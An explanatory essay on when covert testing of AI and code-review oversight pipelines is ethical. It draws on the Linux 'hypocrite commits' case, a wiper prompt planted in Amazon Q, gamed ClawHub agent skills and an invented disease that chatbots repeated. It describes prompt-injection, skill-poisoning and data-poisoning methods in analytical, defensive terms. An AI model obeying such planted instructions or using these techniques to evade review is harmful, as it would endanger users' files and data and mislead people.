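# When Covert Adversarial Testing of AI Oversight Pipelines Is Ethically Permissible

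## What is covert testing of an AI oversight pipeline?

Covert testing of an AI oversight pipeline means planting something that should fail the pipeline's checks, without telling the people who run those checks, to see whether they catch it. An oversight pipeline is the series of human and automated checks that code, data, models or outputs pass before an organisation accepts them, trains on them, releases them or leaves them running. The planted item is usually an inert exploit, which is a flaw or payload that looks real but that the tester has built so it can't do the damage it appears to do. If the checks miss it, they might also have missed a real exploit.

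Companies have long paid people to attack their computers in this way. In an oversight pipeline, the practice becomes a moral problem because people do many of the checks, and the test works by misleading them, just as University of Minnesota researchers misled the maintainers of the Linux kernel in 2020.

A covert test is one that some people do not know about, but usage differs on whether anyone in charge must have agreed to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for federal agencies. Its glossary entry *Covert Testing* covers only tests that upper management knows about and permits but the IT staff do not know about. Secrecy and permission are better treated separately, because many of the hard cases are secret tests that nobody in charge had agreed to.

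"Red team" has the same problem. In security, NIST's *red team* entry defines it as a group "authorized and organized" to imitate an adversary's attack. AI researchers use the term more loosely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to outsiders who probe released AI systems, with or without the company's explicit consent. So a report that researchers red-teamed an AI product doesn't establish whether anyone authorized the test.

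### From submission to release

Tarn, an invented company, sells appointment software to medical clinics. An engineer there asks an AI coding agent to add a feature that exports appointment records. The agent writes the code and opens a pull request, which describes a proposed change and lets others review it before it joins the main codebase. An AI reviewer reads the request and posts comments. Then a human reviewer reads the change and approves it or sends it back. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which a review agent checks for syntax errors and policy violations before human review begins.

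Tarn's build system packages each approved change into the next release, which reaches the clinics after a last round of automated checks. Tarn also copies approved code into the training data for its own coding model, so a change approved today affects the suggestions engineers get next year. Once a release is live, monitoring staff watch for odd behaviour, such as records leaving a clinic's server at three in the morning. Tarn publishes one component as open source and takes changes to it from strangers.

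A tester could plant something at any of four points.

| Point | What the tester plants | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A pull request containing a disabled security flaw | Whether the automated or the human reviewer objects |
| Training data | Doctored code samples among those bound for the model | Whether Tarn's data checks remove them before training |
| Deployment | A release package that differs from what the reviewers approved | Whether the release checks catch the mismatch |
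| Monitoring | A harmless program that imitates data theft on a live system | Whether anyone notices, and how quickly they respond |

Some of these tests are easier to undo than others. A tester can withdraw a pull request in a minute, before it reaches anybody outside Tarn. A doctored sample that has gone into a training run is much harder to undo, since deleting the file does not delete what the model learned from it. Tests of deployment and monitoring happen in or close to real clinics.

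Tarn's managers might have good reasons to want the review stage tested. AI tools now produce pull requests faster than people can review them, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which cites a mid-sized company where AI review largely replaced human review because of an order to double output with AI. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes the company's AI reviewer as a first pass that posts no comment in 29% of reviews. The lack of comments could mean that the code is fine or that the tool missed something. *The Pulse*, from the industry newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, repeats a claim, which it labels as hearsay, that some developers simply approve a change when the AI reviewer has raised nothing of substance. But Tarn would not learn much more by asking its own reviewers whether they still read the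 code.

### Who is involved and what they could lose

Tarn is the pipeline owner, the organisation with authority over the checks. If a test goes wrong, it could lose money, customers and the confidence of its own staff. It could also be harmed if nobody ever tests the checks, because it may keep relying on one that stopped working a year ago.

The reviewers are the people whose judgement the test measures, such as the engineer who approves the change, the colleague who vets the training data, and whoever monitors the alarms at night. At the least they lose time, and they may also lose standing. A manager who finds out which engineer approved the planted flaw may take it into account when setting pay, even if the engineer missed it because there were forty other requests in the queue.

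The test can also affect bystanders, who are not part of it. For Tarn, these are the clinics and their patients. Suppose the night engineer notices the imitation data theft and properly shuts down the booking system. The clinics open in the morning without a patient list and lose a day's work, even though nothing in the planted program could have hurt them.

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* describes how some organisations appoint a trusted third party to make sure that defenders do not launch a response before someone has checked whether the attack is real. A control team does the same job from inside the organisation. Its members are the few insiders who know that a covert test is under way and can stop it. They follow rules of engagement, which are written limits on targets, methods, times and contacts, together with the conditions for stopping. One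 stopping point in NIST's guide is when the tester's next step could do a certain type of damage. By then the tester has shown that the damage was possible and does not need to cause it.

Fooling an automated reviewer can wrong people, even though the reviewer itself has no job or reputation to lose. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) define deception in security research as a false or misleading statement about identity, motives or method, made by a researcher or a system under the researcher's control to another party or that party's system, in order to gain information or access or to measure the response. This definition includes deceiving a machine. They consider that less directly troubling than deceiving a person, but add that deceiving people indirectly is still deceiving them. At Tarn, when the automated reviewer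 misses the flaw and posts nothing, the human reviewer takes the silence as a good sign, so the test deceives the human reviewer too.

### Four permissions

The question of whether a tester had permission has four possible meanings, and a good deal of argument about covert tests comes from people using different ones.

Authorisation is the pipeline owner's permission to test, which Tarn's chief technology officer can give. Informed consent is an individual's agreement to take part in a study after hearing what it involves, and the chief technology officer cannot give it on an engineer's behalf. The glossary of the Government of Canada's *TCPS 2 (2022)*, the national policy on research with human participants, adds that consent must be voluntary and ongoing. Covert testing makes both informed and ongoing consent difficult, since people cannot withdraw from a study they don't know about. Standing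 consent and debriefing partly address these problems. Standing consent is agreement given in advance to unannounced tests, without knowing when they will happen or which items are planted. In a debriefing after a deceptive study, the researchers tell participants what they did and why, and what the participants can do about it.

An ethics board is a committee that reviews research on people. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB, and federal regulations known as the Common Rule govern its work. Under the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns lie outside science and someone with no other tie to the institution. Its approval means that the research may go ahead at an institution, within the limits set by the board and by other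 institutional and federal requirements. Approval does not give the researchers authority over Tarn or mean that Tarn's reviewers have agreed to anything.

Boards do not review everything, either. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate, and it defines research as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A board will probably never hear about a test that Tarn runs on its own night shift for its own purposes.

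Whether a reviewer is a research subject at all is also debatable. A researcher who plants a flaw at Tarn may claim to be studying the review process, not the reviewer. This claim has some merit under the American definition of a human subject as a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information. It is much weaker under the Canadian definition of a participant as anyone whose responses to a researcher's interventions bear on the research question, because the reviewer's decision whether to approve the change is such a response.

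Finally, a test is legal if the law where it is run allows it. Xiao and colleagues find that many academics either never consider legal risk or assume that the ethics board has dealt with it. The researchers advise assessing law and ethics separately.

A test at Tarn could have any one of these permissions and lack the other three:

- *Authorisation alone.* The chief technology officer wants to know whether an infiltrator could get in, and lets a tester join as a contractor on a forged driving licence. The reviewers know nothing and no board has seen the plan. The forgery may still be a crime, because an employer's signature does not license a false identity document.
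- *Informed consent alone.* Tarn's reviewers are curious about their own performance. They agree that a friend from another firm may slip flaws into their queue over the next few months, and they lend him a login. Everyone whose judgement is at stake has said yes. Tarn has not, no board is involved, and an outsider using a borrowed login may well be breaking the law on computer misuse.
- *Board approval alone.* A university researcher's ethics board accepts that the study can proceed without the reviewers' consent. The researcher then takes a paid contract at Tarn under a false name in order to submit flawed changes. Tarn never agreed, the reviewers do not know, and collecting wages under a false name invites a fraud claim that the board may not have considered.
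- *Legality alone.* A stranger with no university behind her sends an inert flaw, under her own name, to Tarn's open-source component. In some countries this may break no law. But nobody at Tarn authorised it, a reviewer who never agreed to take part spends an evening on it, and no board weighed whether the evening was worth spending. If she has done something wrong, it has to be something other than breaking the law.

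The four are connected in practice. Xiao and colleagues think the target's consent removes most of the legal risk under fraud and computer misuse laws. In the Tarn case the target is the company, so its consent greatly reduces an authorised tester's legal risk but doesn't change the engineers' position.

### Why testers want secrecy

People behave differently when they know they are being tested. If Tarn tells its reviewers on Monday to expect a planted flaw that week, they will probably read every line until Friday. Tarn will then learn how well they review when warned, but real attackers give no warning. NIST makes the same point about system administrators, saying that a covert test gives a better indication of everyday security because the staff lack "heightened awareness".

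According to NIST, however, announced tests cost less, carry less risk and are more common than covert ones. Staff who know about a test can help limit its effects and may learn from watching it. A covert test is slow because the tester has to avoid notice. It also misses many vulnerabilities because its purpose is to show what damage an adversary could do. If Tarn wants a list of the weak points in its release process, it should announce the test and let everyone help.

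The case for secrecy is fairly narrow. It depends on wanting to know how the checks perform when nobody expects a test. Whether the question requires secrecy matters to ethics boards too. The University of Waterloo's *Deception including mild deception and more than mild deception* accepts deception only where other study designs would not answer the research question. How much warning would spoil the answer is an empirical matter, and telling reviewers that a test will come sometime this year may change their habits far less than telling them it will come this week.

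The main objection to covert testing is that the tester deceives people and uses their work for a purpose they never agreed to. A reviewer who does not know about the test cannot refuse to take part, and a debriefing comes too late to give them that choice.

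## What happened when researchers sent flawed patches to Linux?

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to email deliberately flawed patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, to see whether reviewers would accept them. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs much of the world's computing infrastructure. Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student, and Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor, called the patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a project's code). They did not have the kernel project's authorisation or the reviewers' consent.

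### How a patch reaches the kernel

Anyone can propose a change to Linux by emailing a patch, a short text showing which lines to add and remove, to a public mailing list. The maintainer of that part of the kernel reads the patch and replies on the list, where anyone else can do the same. If the maintainer accepts the patch, it goes into a code repository and from there towards the main kernel. Automated tools constantly check these repositories, but it is mostly people who judge whether a change makes sense.

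People further up the chain often don't read the change again. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, explained this to Wu in August 2020 in emails that the researchers published in the University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021). He counted about 4,000 contributors a year, 1,000 of them new. He wrote that he trusted people to be around to fix their mistakes, not to be right every time.

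Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, gave a practical reason for relying on trust, in a comment under Edge's *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN. To verify that a patch fixes a real problem, a reviewer has to repeat the analysis the contributor supposedly did, which is extremely time-consuming. The project could not have grown if every reviewer had done that. Contributors stake their reputations instead, which is one reason the kernel's rules require them to sign patches under an identity that lets the project hold them accountable.

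### The researchers' plan

Wu and Lu (2020) described the design in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, four months after the experiment. They found three real but minor bugs and, for each, wrote a patch under five lines long that seemed to fix the bug but introduced a worse one. They also prepared three correct patches. If a maintainer replied that a flawed patch looked good, the researchers would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and offer the correct version. The flawed code would exist only in email.

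The researchers reported that everything had gone this way and that in all three cases the maintainers had confirmed they would not go ahead with the patches. The emails the researchers published the following April don't match this account.

### What happened to each patch

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports kernel development, has a Technical Advisory Board of kernel developers. In its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), the board traced five patches to two invented people, "James Bond" and "George Acosta". Four of the patches were part of the study. The patch numbers below are the researchers' own and do not follow the order in which they sent the patches.

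| Patch | Sent in 2020 | The board's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 August | The maintainer accepted it. It was valid, because the researchers had misunderstood the code. | They believed it flawed when they sent it, later found that it was valid, and let it go ahead. |
| 2 | 9 August | Maintainers quickly rejected it as a copy of an earlier bad patch. | It was flawed. They had not known about the earlier patch, which someone else wrote and which maintainers accepted and then reverted in 2019. |
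| 3 | 20 August | A reviewer quickly saw that it was wrong and suggested corrections, which the sender ignored. | It was flawed. The reviewer found other problems and missed the planted one. |
| 4 | 21 August | The maintainer found it incorrect and suggested changes. The sender apologised. | It was flawed. The maintainer found another problem and missed the planted one. |
| 5 | 4 August | Maintainers ignored it, because by the time they came to it they knew that the name was false. | It was a genuine fix, outside the study, which they sent from the false account by accident. |

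The study sent three flawed patches, and by both accounts maintainers approved none of them, so the researchers never had to step in and stop one. They still wrote in their disclosure that they had aborted all three as planned. It would be more accurate to say that the maintainers objected and the researchers didn't send improved versions.

The board concluded that its review process had "worked as intended", which is also a bit generous. If the researchers are right about patches 3 and 4, reviewers rejected two of the three flawed patches without noticing the planted flaw. The program committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper, similarly said that the developers had rejected the patches for reasons "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves" (IEEE S&P, 2021). A malicious contributor might have corrected the other problems and resubmitted the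 patches. It is unknown whether the reviewers would have caught the planted flaw the second time, and finding out would have meant deceiving them for longer.

### From the paper to the ban

The conference accepted the paper in November 2020. Its four reviewers put it in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed up. Security researchers objected after Lu posted the abstract on Twitter. In a letter to the conference chairs, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other signatories said that they saw no sign of ethics review and that members of the kernel's core team had never heard of the study. The chairs asked the authors to consult their university's ethics board, which decided, months after the experiment, that the work was not research on human subjects. The conference kept the paper in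 its program.

On 6 April 2021, Aditya Pakki, another member of Lu's group, sent the kernel developers some patches unrelated to the study. Two developers objected to one of them. On 20 April, Kroah-Hartman told Pakki to stop submitting "known-invalid patches" and accused his professor of playing with the review process to get a paper. Pakki answered that the patches came from a new bug-finding tool he had written, and that the tool was evidently not very good. Kroah-Hartman didn't believe him and, as Edge reported, told maintainers to reject anything from the university's addresses by default. He also prepared to remove 190 of the university's earlier patches, with 68 more to check by hand. Some patches had already needed reverting or repair, and he took this as proof that the submissions were "almost universally wrong".

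The re-review did not support that. Developers went back over 435 commits, and the board sorted them as follows:

- 349 were correct.
- 39 were incorrect and needed fixing.
- 25 had been incorrect, but other developers had already fixed or reverted them.
- 12 no longer mattered, because the code they changed was gone.
- 9 were older than the research group.
- 1 came out at its author's request.

About 80% of the patches were fine, and the board did not identify any deliberate flaws beyond those in the August 2020 study. Checking this took many people. Kroah-Hartman thanked more than 80 developers when he submitted the resulting corrections, which reverted 37 patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University*.

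The researchers, Lu, Wu and Pakki, had meanwhile apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), calling the study a breach of trust and asking for forgiveness. Two days later, on 26 April, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper because they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or leave it standing as a model for others. The conference's chairs had been planning to vote on whether to retract it.

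The program committee discussed the paper in more than 170 recorded interactions, by its own count, and found that it breached the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computer research in the United States. It cited the deception, the lack of debriefing and the risk of putting bugs into critical software. It also admitted that it had missed the reviewer's ethical concern and should not have let the authors seek an ethics board's decision after the work was done. For 2022 it set up a research ethics committee with the power to reject papers regardless of technical merit. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) count the case among the controversies that made security researchers take ethics more seriously.

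Some kernel developers thought their own side had also behaved badly. In a reply to the board's report, Pavel Machek wrote that there had been deception in 2020 but none in 2021. Yet as late as 29 April, the project had accused the university's contributors of bad faith in the messages accompanying the reverts. Machek asked whether the project owed them an apology too. He quoted an exchange in which Kees Cook, a board member, conceded that the phrasing was "sub-optimal". A few days later, Cook accepted the university's apology and thanked the group for its earlier bug fixes.

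### The complaints and the defence

People objected to several different things, and the researchers' answers are better on some than on others.

Wu and Lu admitted that they had wasted maintainers' time, but said that the patches were tiny and that the exercise had helped to fix three real bugs. The claim about the bugs is doubtful, because the sender of patch 3 ignored the reviewer's corrections and, according to the board, submitted nothing more in that area. The maintainer had been trying to teach someone who looked like a beginner, and the board called this treatment "especially hurtful" coming from an educational institution.

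The August emails took up little time. The re-review in 2021 took far more, and how much of that to blame on the study is debatable. Kroah-Hartman misjudged Pakki's patches and chose to suspect everything the university had ever sent. But the researchers had made that suspicion reasonable. For eight months they did not say which patches were fake, so nobody outside the group could rule out others. Ariadne Conill complained on a security mailing list two days after the ban that the paper did not identify them. The researchers said they were protecting the people who had replied, whose names would become public along with the emails. That was a fair concern, but when they finally asked those people for consent, they got it in two days. A debriefing in August 2020 would have taken a handful of emails and might have made most of the re-review unnecessary.

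The researchers gave a similar reason for using false names, saying that a random email account would stop anyone from tracing the maintainers through the researchers' own correspondence. The false names offered some protection, but they also made the patches harder to find and check. Contributors to Linux also have to agree to a legal statement about the code they submit, the Developer's Certificate of Origin, and the researchers did so under invented identities. Kroah-Hartman asked for the removal of patch 1, the valid one, for this reason alone. The kernel project has occasionally allowed contributors to use pseudonyms when some maintainers knew who they really were. A tester could have asked for the same arrangement, and the maintainers who knew the name could have served as a control team.

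The researchers' defence is strongest on the risk to users, since no flawed patch from the study entered the kernel. It's less clear that their precautions were the reason. Their plan assumed that somebody would say "looks good" before applying a patch, leaving time to withdraw it. But by the board's account, they asked about the one patch that a maintainer accepted only after it had been accepted. They had believed it was flawed when they sent it, and then learned that it was fine. Had it been flawed, they would have had to ask the maintainer to remove it. It did no harm because they had misread the code, and they could presumably also have mistaken a dangerous patch for a safe one.

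Automated systems copy accepted changes into other versions of the kernel. Linderud and Torres-Arias had worried that if a flaw was corrected late, these systems might copy it without the fix.

The last complaint was that nobody in charge knew about the experiment. The researchers wrote in their open letter that they couldn't ask the maintainers for permission, "or they would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". During the row, Jan Engelhardt likewise argued on a security mailing list that warning the community would ruin the research. He also warned that an angry response might only teach future researchers to hide better.

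This is a good argument against telling the reviewers, but a weak one against telling two or three senior people who would then stay out of the reviews. That would have taken some care because senior people in the project review patches too (Kroah-Hartman replied in the thread about patch 2), but with thousands of contributors it was surely possible. When Wu and Lu withdrew the paper, they acknowledged that they should have had community leaders approve the goals and methods beforehand.

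In December 2020, the researchers claimed that the community was informed because they had written to it about malicious contributors and reported their findings before submitting the paper. The University of Minnesota's disclosure includes the emails. In the first, dated 27 August, Wu asked how maintainers dealt with people who deliberately send bad patches, and attributed the observations in it to "our patching experience". Wu did not mention that the group had just sent several such patches itself. Patch 1, which the group at first took to be one of them, had not yet received a reply.

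### What the study added

Wu and Lu themselves wrote that bug-introducing patches were a known problem. When Wu suggested that manual review might miss some, Kroah-Hartman replied, "We are human, no development process can prevent this." The conference's reviewers also knew that a malicious contributor could try to plant a flaw, but they were impressed by the paper's explanation of why this might be easier than people expected. Much of that explanation rested on an analysis of 138 earlier patches that had introduced bugs, which the researchers could do without deceiving anyone.

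The live experiment added very little. The researchers sent three flawed patches, and all three failed. Even if reviewers overlooked the planted flaw in two of them, three patches are far too few to estimate how often that happens, and the study had no comparison group. The program committee judged that the experiments did not provide convincing evidence for the paper's main claims, and found its description of the patches "in some cases misleading". The public archive already contained a patch nearly identical to Patch 2, which maintainers had accepted in 2019 and later reverted. That patch is better evidence that such a flaw can get through than anything the researchers obtained by deception.

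The re-review was more informative than the experiment because it examined patches that had actually passed review, and many more of them. It found more than 60 incorrect commits that reviewers had accepted from contributors who were trying to help. Other developers had caught 25 of these on their own, and the rest stayed in place until the re-review. The commits all came from one university, and "incorrect" covers everything from trivial errors to security holes, so this isn't a failure rate for Linux as a whole.

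A demonstration can also be useful because it makes people act on something they already know. Wu and Lu gave an example from 2013, when Lu and others got a malicious app through Apple's review process and Apple soon strengthened its system. Giacomo Tesio, replying to the open letter, thanked the Minnesota group for exposing what he saw as the kernel project's complacency and hoped for more such experiments, done in secret. Tarreau answered that everyone had long known the project needed more reviewers. He said people were reviewing patches in the evening, in their spare time, and suggested that Tesio help.

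I think the evidence favors Tarreau in this exchange, because the experiment did not get a flaw accepted and its recommendations were mostly familiar. Wu and Lu proposed better automated testing, more maintainers and a pledge by contributors not to introduce bugs intentionally. Kroah-Hartman had already told Wu that the project ran many tools and would welcome help improving them. Some reviewers did become warier of strangers. Edge quoted Guenter Roeck, a kernel developer, as saying that he was now much less inclined to accept minor fixes from people he didn't know. Edge expected the extra scrutiny to do some good, though it will also fall on honest newcomers.

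The committee thought a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have been at least as valuable scientifically, with much less potential for harm. It did not explain how such an experiment would account for people reviewing more carefully when they know they are being watched. Researchers might partly avoid this problem by recruiting developers for a general study of code review and mixing a few flawed patches in with ordinary ones. The developers would then have agreed to take part in a study, though without knowing its full purpose.

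### The kernel's rules for researchers

After the affair, the board promised a document on best practices for research groups. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* allow researchers to study the code, mailing-list posts and other public material without asking, if they follow ordinary research ethics. For active research on how developers behave, researchers must fully disclose the research to each developer involved and get their explicit agreement. Developers have consented to receive contributions made in good faith, not deliberately flawed patches.

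The guidelines discourage even surveys. Corbet (2023) proposed that section because surveys distract developers and yield little useful data. Under the guidelines, researchers who send genuine patches should explain how they found the problem, which tools they used and how they tested the fix. Pakki might have faced less suspicion in 2021 if he had followed a similar rule.

These rules are stricter than what Wu and Lu said they should have done. They regretted not getting authorisation from community leaders, but the guidelines ask for the informed consent of every developer in the study. That rules out a covert test by an outside researcher, even if the project's leaders would welcome it. The guidelines do list a private address for the Technical Advisory Board, so a researcher can ask questions without alerting all the reviewers.

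## Can a planted exploit be made harmless?

Testers usually defend a planted exploit by saying that they have disabled it, so it can't hurt anyone. Disabling it does remove the most obvious danger, but five others remain:

- It might run after all, because the tester made a mistake or someone else altered it.
- It might collect information about the people who run it.
- It might spread to places where the tester can't get it back.
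- It can cost people time and trust, even if they find it quickly.
- It might show attackers a method that works.

Most of these dangers didn't arise with the Minnesota researchers' flawed patches, which never got beyond email, but they did in four AI cases between 2024 and 2026, when planted material reached the public.

### The wiping command in Amazon Q

In July 2025, a hacker added an instruction to Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The hacker claimed to have gained access after sending a pull request to the tool's public code on 13 July. On 17 July, Amazon shipped the instruction to customers in version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), users had installed the extension more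 than 964,000 times, a total that covers all versions since its launch.

Amazon found no damage to customers' systems. The hacker said the command was "a wiper designed to be defective", meant as a warning and to see whether Amazon would admit to bad security. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says a syntax error stopped the code from working. Both could be true, since the syntax error may have been the deliberate defect. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, because a bungled attack and a deliberately broken one can look the same in the code.

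NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the code as "inert". But according to the same entry, the code started running when a user launched the extension and failed only when it tried to call Amazon Q.

If the hacker was telling the truth, everyone who installed version 1.84.0 was protected only by a deliberate mistake of a kind that programmers routinely fix. Someone who had copied the code into their own product might have repaired the mistake without knowing its purpose. The hacker could have avoided this risk by replacing the deletion command with an instruction to write "test" in a log file, which would have proved equally well that Amazon could ship a stranger's instructions to its customers.

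It is even harder to be sure that an exploit written in plain language is harmless. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, told the technology news site The Stack that a file of instructions for an AI agent may look innocent, but "what actually matters is how the AI interprets those instructions". He was warning users, but testers face the same problem. A planted prompt may do nothing when tested on one model, but a model released a month later may carry it out.

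### Two skills on ClawHub

O'Reilly had just run an experiment of his own on OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on the user's computer and can work with their messages, files and accounts. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, first released it as Clawdbot and then renamed it Moltbot. Users extend it with skills, packages of instructions and code that anyone can publish on a registry called ClawHub (originally ClawdHub). The registry had no review process at the time, according to Pluto Security's *Clawing Out*. The only check left to test was the judgement of ordinary users choosing a skill, who were therefore both reviewers and bystanders.

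MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, dates the demonstration to 26 January 2026. O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" and used a flaw in the registry to push its download count above 4,000 with fake downloads. The inflated count attracted real ones. Within eight hours, by his tally, 16 developers in seven countries had run the skill. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, they then saw the message "YOU JUST GOT PWNED (harmlessly.)" on their screens. O'Reilly ended the experiment there.

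In March 2026 the security company Silverfort did something similar on a much larger scale. ClawHub had by then limited how downloads were counted, but Silverfort found a way around the limits and pushed its own skill, an email and calendar tool, to the top of its category. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports about 3,900 executions in six days, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. The number of users may be smaller, because one person can run a skill many times.

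The two skills differed most in what they collected. O'Reilly, writing as orlyjamie (2026), said in *What Would Elon Do?* that the original skill sent only an anonymous ping to count executions. He also counted countries, so he must have received something that revealed location, presumably the network address that comes with any ping, but that is close to the minimum a skill could collect. Silverfort's skill sent back the username and domain name of whoever ran it. Together these often identify a person and their employer, and a real attacker would want a list of people who run strangers' code on company machines.

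Silverfort describes its payload as "intentionally low-impact and non-destructive", which is a fair description of its effect on users' computers. But the report does not mention notifying the people whose names the company collected, or deleting the data. O'Reilly's users at least learned immediately that something had happened to them.

Silverfort doesn't seem to have needed the usernames. A simple counter would have recorded the executions, and domain names alone would have shown that companies were affected. Silverfort could have proved that the download count was open to abuse by inflating the count of an empty skill. In a separate part of the experiment that involved no strangers, Silverfort asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks, and the agent chose the planted one because it had the highest score.

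Running the skill on people's machines probably didn't get the flaw fixed any sooner. The maintainers fixed it within 24 hours of Silverfort's report, and Silverfort praised their cooperation. The best argument for the live run is that 3,900 executions of a plausible office tool are harder to dismiss than 16 victims of a joke about Elon Musk. That might have mattered if the maintainers had needed persuading.

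A company with a product to promote also has a reason to leave its planted skill up longer, because reaching more agents makes better advertising. Silverfort's report recommends the company's own security plugin. In June 2026 another company, AIR, said that its planted skill had reached 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) treated that figure sceptically because AIR was launching a skill marketplace.

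### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information from the internet ends up in AI models. In early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by screens, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). She was testing whatever filters lay between the web and a chatbot's answers. She said on Scientific American's podcast, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had expected some kind of filter to stop the preprints.

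By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania, an invented disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some of these answers came in response to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids.

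Real researchers then cited it in a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). In one sentence of their discussion, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and said that research on its mechanism was under way. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, because a peer-reviewed journal had now mentioned it.

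As a precaution, the team had consulted doctors and patients and filled the preprints with clues that the research was fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the text says the entire paper is made up. When Osmanovic Thunström tried chatbots, they suggested bixonimania only after ruling out more likely causes, such as allergies. The harm to patients was probably small, although someone with sore eyes might have bought glasses they didn't need or put off seeing a doctor.

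But the clues did very little to stop the spread. A warning inside a document only helps people who read it, and the experiment was about systems and authors that might not. A plan for withdrawing the disease once chatbots began repeating it, which happened within a few months, would have been more useful. The journal article came out in November 2024 and wasn't retracted until March 2026. The preprint server has since taken down both papers, but too late for any model already trained on them. Osmanovic Thunström can't say how many other authors cited them in papers that reviewers stopped.

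Skills can spread in a similar way. Pluto Security found that malicious skills were still available through other marketplaces after ClawHub had removed them, because those marketplaces copy skills automatically. One of them, SkillsMP, listed more than 145,000 skills. Pluto was investigating real malware, but these marketplaces would copy a tester's skill too. O'Reilly replaced his skill with a version that runs no commands and collects nothing, and a third-party registry, ClawKit, lists that version as "Official Verified". Replacing a skill may work better than deleting it, since a registry that copies the new version at least gets a harmless one.

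### Time and trust

Some of the work that follows a test would have been necessary anyway. ClawHub's maintainers had to fix the download counter whether or not anybody planted a skill, and Amazon had to replace a credential that had too many permissions. Testers are responsible only for the extra work of finding the planted item, working out whether it is harmless, and removing it.

At Amazon this took some effort. The company couldn't take the hacker's word that the command was defective, so it removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0, released a new version and told every customer to upgrade, including people who had made their own copies. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports that Amazon first said the code had not affected end users, and later that it had reached them but failed to run. Amazon needed time to establish this, and customers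 reading the news couldn't check it themselves, so a disabled exploit was about as alarming to them as a real one. The same uncertainty is why the Linux re-review took so much work.

The retraction of the dermatology article is harder to assess. In *Retraction* (2026), the journal's editor-in-chief said that the article contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and that staff had lost confidence in the work. The authors disagreed with the decision. They had evidently not read the preprint carefully, if at all, and the journal's referees had also missed the problem. Still, the authors lost a publication partly because of a trap that another research group had left in the literature, and they had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

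Volunteers can lose patience too. While O'Reilly's findings were circulating, Steinberger complained on X about "the amount of crap I get for putting out a hobby project for free" and about researchers demanding payment for the flaws they found. He did not name O'Reilly, who had sent fixes of his own and told 404 Media that Steinberger had been responsive and had "no ego about it". Steinberger may have welcomed O'Reilly and still been worn out by the attention. Neither The Stack nor 404 Media quotes any of the 16 developers who ran the skill.

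### Did the tests help attackers?

OpenSourceMalware (2026), a site that tracks malicious code, dates the first skills in a real criminal campaign on ClawHub to 27 January 2026, the day after O'Reilly's demonstration. Hundreds of malicious skills followed.

The timing is only weak evidence that O'Reilly prompted the attacks. One day is not long to plan a campaign, and the attackers that Pluto describes mostly impersonated popular skills, whereas O'Reilly had faked a new skill's popularity. As he pointed out, criminals have been inflating download counts for years. They could easily have noticed an unguarded registry without his help. His posts may have encouraged some later attackers and made some users more careful, but nobody has measured either effect.

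Silverfort reduced this danger by reporting the flaw privately before publishing the details. But its skill collected executions for six days. If those days came before the report, as seems likely, the flaw stayed open for that long after Silverfort found it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. By delaying the fix, a live demonstration can help even attackers who never hear about it.

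### Stopping before publication

Global Witness, a campaign group, tests how social media platforms screen ads. It submits ads that break the rules, often with false claims about elections, waits for the platform's decision and withdraws the ads before anyone can see them. According to the group, this is possible because TikTok and YouTube say they review ads before publishing them.

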